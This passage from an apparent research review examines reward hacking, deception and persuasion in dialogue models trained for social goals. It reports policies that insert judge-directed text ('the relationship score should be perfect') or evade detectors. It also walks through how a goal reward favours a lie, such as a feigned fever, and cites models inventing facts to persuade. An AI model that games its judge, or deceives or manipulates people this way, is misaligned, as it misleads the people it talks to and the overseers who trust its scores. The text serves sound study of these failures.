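A simulated partner can change which behaviour works best. This is a greater danger than inflating every policy's score by the same amount, which alone would not mislead a developer. Suppose a blunt request for the blanket succeeds with 80 per cent of simulated Williams, and asking what bothers him leads to success with 75 per cent. With people, the figures might be 30 and 50 per cent. Training with the simulated partner would then teach Mia to make the blunt request.

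Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, trace the problem to training assistants for helpfulness, which pushes models towards a uniform and "overly agreeable" manner. This is useful in an assistant but unrealistic when a model plays a difficult friend. The researchers therefore trained OSim, an eight-billion-parameter model, to imitate people. They started with a version of Qwen3 without assistant training and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including online discussions and people's conversations with chatbots. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of 23 tasks and combined what these models had learned.

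OSim's replies were about as long as people's, while the same base model with ordinary assistant training wrote replies about twice as long. In the customer service test, which OSim was not trained on, it scored 93.2 for its reactions to errors, almost the same as people's score. Its overall score was 75.4, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's.

However, more realistic reactions did not lead to more realistic success rates. The agent's success rate with OSim differed from its rate with people by 25.5 percentage points, more than twice the difference with DeepSeek-V3.1. By contrast, GPT-4o's style was very unlike people's, but its success rates were almost as close to people's as two groups of people's rates were to each other. A developer choosing a partner model therefore needs to check both how it talks and how often it agrees.

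OSim's result on SOTOPIA-hard shows why realism is hard to measure with a judge. OSim scored 49.2 out of 100, compared with 31.9 for GPT-5.5. But the judge was GPT-5-nano, which had also supplied the rewards in training, and in early runs the policy had learned to write text aimed at the judge. Even with a different judge, a high score for achieving goals would not show that OSim was a realistic partner, since real people often fail to get what they want.

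### When the simulation reveals too much

A simulation can also be unrealistic because the characters know each other's goals. The easiest way to generate a conversation is to give one model both characters' goals and have it write all the lines. Mia can then offer the compromise William would accept without having to find out what it is.

*Is This the Real Life? Is This Just Fantasy?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares conversations written with knowledge of both speakers' private information to conversations in which each speaker knew only its own. Models achieved their goals more often in the first setup and struggled in the second, which resembles a conversation between people.

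SOTOPIA usually hides each speaker's goal from the other, which avoids the most direct form of this problem. Self-play also keeps the goals separate, but both speakers have the same habits of speech and reasoning, which may help them understand each other's hints. A policy could also acquire the problem by training on example conversations written by a model that knows both goals.

Yu and colleagues showed the annotators who rated transcripts both characters' goals, an advantage that no participant has. An annotator who knows that William dislikes closeness may admire Mia's immediate offer to take turns, while William might wonder why she gave up on sharing so quickly.

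### Testing trained models with people

Someone reading a conversation can assess whether William agreed, but only William can say whether he felt respected, or whether he agreed just to end the conversation. Yu and colleagues leave tests of SOTOPIA-RL with human partners to future work. Their definition of reward hacking includes gains that don't carry over to interactions with people, so the readers' scores only partly test for it.

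Negotiation research has tested this further because people can play the same game as the policy. Lewis and colleagues found that gains in simulation didn't carry over to negotiations with people, and Chawla and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward and the training partner. But in both studies people divided points with a stranger, so they had no friendship to protect.

Dialogue models with social goals could be tested as in the customer service study, which kept the agent, the tasks and the scoring the same and replaced only the simulated customer with a person. A version for SOTOPIA could give volunteers William's profile and goal and have them talk to the cloned model, the model trained on the goal reward alone, or SOTOPIA-RL, without telling them which. A judge would score the conversations as usual, and the volunteers would report whether they had been persuaded, how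 they felt about Mia, and whether they would want to speak to her again.

Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing comparison of transcripts. With a standard deviation of 2, it would need about 175 conversations per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points. Testing every method on the same scenarios would reduce this number, because some of the variation comes from the scenarios. Three methods might still require several hundred conversations, about as many as the customer service study collected.

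People acting out a dispute may also behave differently from people in a real one. A volunteer playing William isn't cold and won't have to travel home with Mia. Volunteers may give in more easily, or hold out longer, because the outcome has no consequences for them. Trials with real disagreements would avoid this problem, but they would expose people to a policy trained to achieve its goal in the conversation, so researchers would have to tell participants what it was trained to do.

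### Meeting the same person again

Friends, colleagues and regular customers meet repeatedly, and what happened last time affects what works next time. For SOTOPIA's relationship score, a judge estimates the damage to the relationship from a single conversation, but no later conversation follows in which that damage could have an effect.

Goel and Zhu (2025) built *Lifelong-SOTOPIA*, in which the same characters meet in a series of episodes with different scenarios and goals. The models' goal completion and believability declined as the series went on. A better memory system helped, but in scenarios that depended on earlier meetings, even the best models achieved fewer of their goals than people did. Wang and colleagues also list memory loss in very long dialogues as a remaining weakness of SocialRL, along with a tendency to compromise too much.

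Good results in single episodes may therefore be a poor predictor of success in a longer relationship. In OMAR's conversation about dinner, the policy could earn a reward for promising a visit to a salad bar the next day, but a real friend would remember if the visit never happened. Training would account for a broken promise only if the episodes were linked, the partner model had a record of whether the speaker kept the promise, and the reward included the later episodes.

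## Reward hacking, deception and persuasion

Suppose that, while arguing with William over the blanket, Mia remarks that the relationship score for this conversation should be perfect. The remark means nothing to William, but the judge may raise her score because of it. This is reward hacking, because the measured reward rises although Mia hasn't treated William any better. Now suppose she falsely claims to have a fever, and William gives her the blanket. Her high goal score is correct, since she got what she wanted, but few developers would want a model that behaves like this. A more accurate judge would ignore the remark about the score but would still reward the lie.

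### Text written for the judge

When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on SOTOPIA conversations for *ODYSSIM*, it inserted statements much like Mia's remark. They read like evaluations and included claims that the relationship score should be perfect. The researchers added a second language model to detect such statements and subtracted a penalty when it found one. The detected rate fell from roughly 20–25 per cent to nearly zero.

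However, the detector that measured this improvement also set the penalty during training. The policy may have stopped aiming its text at the judge, or it may have learned wording that the detector misses. For example, Mia could keep telling William how much closer she feels to him, which might raise the judge's score without looking like an evaluation. Human readers, or a detector not used in training, could check for this.

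Penalizing mistakes led to a different shortcut in some of the other *ODYSSIM* tasks, where the model had to imitate people's replies and the judge subtracted points for each error. A short, generic reply contains little that could be wrong, so the policy collapsed into answers such as "I'm okay" and "I'm fine". Zhou and colleagues replaced the error count with a rubric and also rewarded replies that resembled the real person's in length and wording. That fix isn't available for SOTOPIA, which has no real reply to compare with. Training on SOTOPIA may also favor longer replies rather than shorter ones, since SOTOPIA-RL's utterances doubled in length during training.

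### Bad turns in conversations that end well

Jiang and colleagues saw a cruder failure when training models with OMAR, their self-play method. The models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages in one utterance. The reward came only at the end of the conversation, so a bad turn could receive a high advantage if the conversation ended well. For example, if a villager in Werewolf recites the rules and the villagers win anyway, training can reinforce the recitation.

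Over many games, recitations would get blame for defeats as well as credit for wins. But if they don't affect who wins, these cancel out, and nothing pushes the model back towards normal speech. Werewolf makes this worse because one team wins even if every player writes nonsense. By contrast, two friends who talked nonsense about a blanket would probably both get low goal scores.

Jiang and colleagues used three remedies:

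- They first trained the model on good conversations, such as games between human experts.
- GPT-5 checked whether each utterance was natural, showed some reasoning, had the right format and avoided the known failures. If an utterance failed, they set its turn-level reward to zero.
- They stopped training when many utterances failed the check or when the model's choice of words kept becoming more random.

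Without these measures, training produced little of use. The filter removes undeserved credit but adds no penalty. If the researchers also applied the filter to lost games, it would have replaced some negative rewards with zero. They still describe reward hacking as a central unsolved problem.

### Why a goal score can reward a lie

Suppose an honest request for the blanket persuades William 40 per cent of the time and the story about the fever persuades him 70 per cent of the time. Mia scores 8 if he agrees and 2 if he doesn't. She averages 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 when she is honest and 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 when she lies. Training on this score favours the lie unless something else lowers its reward by at least 1.8 points on average. If the judge catches one lie in five, the penalty for each caught lie must be more than 9 points.

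The judge may catch very few lies. SOTOPIA stores the characters' profiles, goals and secrets but not Mia's temperature, so the judge can't check her claim. In Lewis and colleagues' negotiations, a judge that sees only the conversation would also have nothing to check the feigned interest against.

SOTOPIA's secret score, one of two among its seven scores that might seem to guard against deception, falls when a speaker reveals a secret or a private intention. Mia could lose points for admitting her real aim and lose none for using a fever as an excuse to hide it. This score may hardly affect training, because Jiang and colleagues found that it was close to zero, its maximum, for every model they compared.

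If the judge notices a lie and treats it as a breach of social norms, the social-rules score can fall, but the lie may still increase the reward overall. If the reward is a plain average of the seven scores, raising the goal score from 2 to 8 adds 6/7 (about 0.86), while lowering the social-rules score from 0 to −5 subtracts only 5/7 (about 0.71).

Standard tests for reward hacking can also miss deception. Yu and colleagues look for gains that depend on one partner or one judge, or that disappear when the model talks with people, so a lie that works on everyone would pass all three tests.

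### Measuring what the listener believes

To detect deception of this kind, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, compared the listener's beliefs with the facts. They simulated four kinds of conversation: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and the bargaining game from *Deal or No Deal?*. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

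$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ utterances. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue.

Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is large and 0.5 that it has a garage. The total error is 1. If two utterances from the seller raise both probabilities to 0.9, the error becomes 1.8 and the misalignment is (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. The seller need not have said anything false, since a true remark about easy parking could have suggested a garage. If the seller doesn't mention parking and the buyer's belief about the garage stays at 0.5, the garage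 adds nothing to the misalignment. A speaker can therefore keep a secret without increasing misalignment, but can also leave a false belief uncorrected.

Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. The next-best measure, the total change in the listener's beliefs, correlated at 0.74, which is too close to 0.79 to show which measure is better with so few dialogues.

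Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce deception. In the house task, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67 for misalignment, compared with 0.20 for the version without that training. In the nutrition task, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.33 and the other scored 0.52. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning reduces deception when accuracy helps with the task and can increase it when misleading the listener helps.

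They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to be less deceptive in the house task. KTO, one of the methods in the table, learns from examples marked as good or bad.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, maximising task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, maximising task reward and minimising deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
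| PPO, minimising deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO lowered misalignment by 77.6 per cent compared with instruction tuning. The percentage is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1. The original measure can be negative when a speaker corrects false beliefs, so a score of 0 on the new scale may not be the point where deception stops.

Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Some developers would prefer imitating filtered dialogues, which removed less of the deception but kept the task reward at 0.52. The table also gives little evidence that maximising the task reward causes deception, because training on that reward with KTO failed to raise it.

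### Competing for an audience

In a clearer test, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, explained their thoughts and chose one. One method trained the model to imitate the version most of them chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict their thoughts.

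The table shows how often GPT-4o found harmful content before training and after text feedback.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
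| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't name a material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. A simulated customer or reader couldn't detect either invention from the message alone.

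Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the share of deceptive pitches rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The sales gain also appears to come from a version of Llama trained by imitation alone, and the rise in deception from one trained with text feedback. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though the model became more popular with its audience, so winning approval doesn't always require more falsehood.

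The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches by Llama, people preferred the trained model's version 56.2 per cent of the time. These were single messages, however, so people could not ask questions about the product.

### Persuading people in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

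A reward model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the speaking model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning because it leaves the speaking model's parameters unchanged. Unlike most of SOTOPIA's rewards, the reward model's predictions were based on changes in real people's opinions.

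With two Llama models, choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. This method made the eight-billion-parameter Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not significantly increase persuasion but made their claims more accurate.

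The loss of accuracy seems to be a by-product of training models to persuade, and the false claims themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Models may simply make more mistakes when they fit more claims into a conversation. But the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect.

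Combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. Across all settings, the average shift was 9.4 points, and 16 per cent of claims were inaccurate. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it is now more persuasive than experts.

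### Persuasion by choosing what to reveal

Persuasion doesn't have to involve false statements. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender influences a receiver by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender announces a rule for revealing information, and the receiver takes that rule into account.

Suppose William will share the blanket if he thinks frost is at least 50 per cent likely, but his initial estimate is 30 per cent. Only Mia sees the forecast. If she reports it faithfully, he shares on 30 per cent of nights. She could instead announce that she will warn him on every frosty night and on three-sevenths of the others. She would then warn him on 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of nights, and half of those would be frosty. William would therefore put the chance of frost at 50 per cent whenever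 he heard a warning, so he would share twice as often.

The theory doesn't treat this as deception because William knows the rule. His beliefs must still average out to his original one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu]=\mu_0, \qquad 0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3.$$

In an ordinary conversation, Mia wouldn't announce a rule. William would take the warning as a statement about the weather, and it would be false half the time.

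Cheng and You trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to argue for claims from online debates and similar collections. The model it tried to persuade, Llama 3.1 8B, rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. Over three rounds of conversation, PPO and GRPO both raised the average shift in this receiver's rating from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With a single message, the shift stayed close to zero. PPO's gain carried over to other receivers, with the shift rising from 1.34 to 1.67 points for Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained persuader moved Mistral far more than the trained one moved Llama, so the choice of receiver affected the shift more than training did.

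Cheng and You present this as persuasion without deception, but the reward depends only on how far the receiver moves towards the desired position. A made-up statistic therefore gets the same reward as a real one with the same effect. The most common strategies in the messages were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact. Without fact-checking, those labels don't show whether the sender selected facts honestly or invented them.

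### Signs that social training can improve safety

Training for social goals doesn't always make behaviour worse. *SOTOPIA-π* tested its models in a scenario where one character wants to injure a third person and the other wants to prevent violence. The researchers ran nine conversations for each model in each role. The table shows the results for the character who wants to cause the injury.

| Model | Stated an intention to injure | Toxic words |
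|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 3.6 |
| Self-reinforcement | 100% | 5.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 7.5 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 44% | 0.9 |

The best model, in the last row, was no more likely than GPT-4 to state an intention to injure, although it used more toxic words. When it played the other character, it was better than Mistral at talking its partner out of the plan and suggested more alternatives than GPT-4. This surprised the researchers because they had trained the model only to achieve social goals, not to be safe.

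The evidence is thin. With nine conversations, 44 per cent is four. Untrained Mistral took a meaningful part in only 22 per cent of its conversations, or two, so if the researchers counted only those, its 100 per cent is two out of two. This difference could easily be chance. Neither cloning nor self-reinforcement lowered the rate by itself, and both increased the number of toxic words, so it isn't clear why combining them should help. The scenario is also unusual because a model that gives up the plan fails at its assigned goal. Better behaviour may therefore mean that the model was less persistent in pursuing a harmful goal, which is not what the training rewarded.

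Yu and colleagues report that SOTOPIA-RL remained safe and its language stayed varied, and cite both findings as evidence against reward hacking. The findings make it less likely that the policy relies on abuse or a few stock phrases. They are weaker evidence of honesty, since a policy can be polite, varied and harmless in general conversation and still mislead William about a fever.

### Comparing the remedies

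A penalty is the most direct remedy, but it works only on behaviour that the developer can detect. Zhou and colleagues could look for talk of scores because it doesn't belong in a conversation between friends. Abdulhai and colleagues could penalise false beliefs because the simulator stored the facts about the house. For the same penalty to work in the blanket example, SOTOPIA would have to store whether Mia has a fever and how cold the night will be. The penalty must also be larger than the reward gained through deception, and the capped deductions in Zhuang and colleagues' hotel negotiations may be too small.

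Rewarding several dimensions makes it harder to succeed by raising one score at the expense of the others. If Mia insults William until he gives up the blanket, a low relationship score can offset her high goal score. The relationship reward does little to discourage a lie that William believes, because he may feel closer to Mia after looking after her. If one judge gives all the scores from one transcript, it can also make the same mistake in each. In *ODYSSIM*, the policy wrote its false evaluations for a judge that scored several dimensions, and the relationship score was one of its targets.

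Rewarding both speakers' goals removes much of the incentive for deception that helps one speaker at the other's expense. Suppose the fever story earns Mia a 9 and William a 2, while taking turns earns her a 7 and him an 8. If only Mia's score counts, the lie earns the higher reward, 9 compared with 7. If the reward is the average of both scores, taking turns earns more, 7.5 compared with 5.5. But a false promise can raise both scores if the episode ends before anyone has to keep it, as in OMAR's conversation about the salad bar. A shared reward also gives two models an incentive to raise the score together, and in the IB-RL sales calls they did so without making more real sales.

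Averaging the two speakers' scores also leaves out anyone who isn't in the conversation. In the injury scenario, two speakers who agreed on a less violent way to hurt the third person might both score well.
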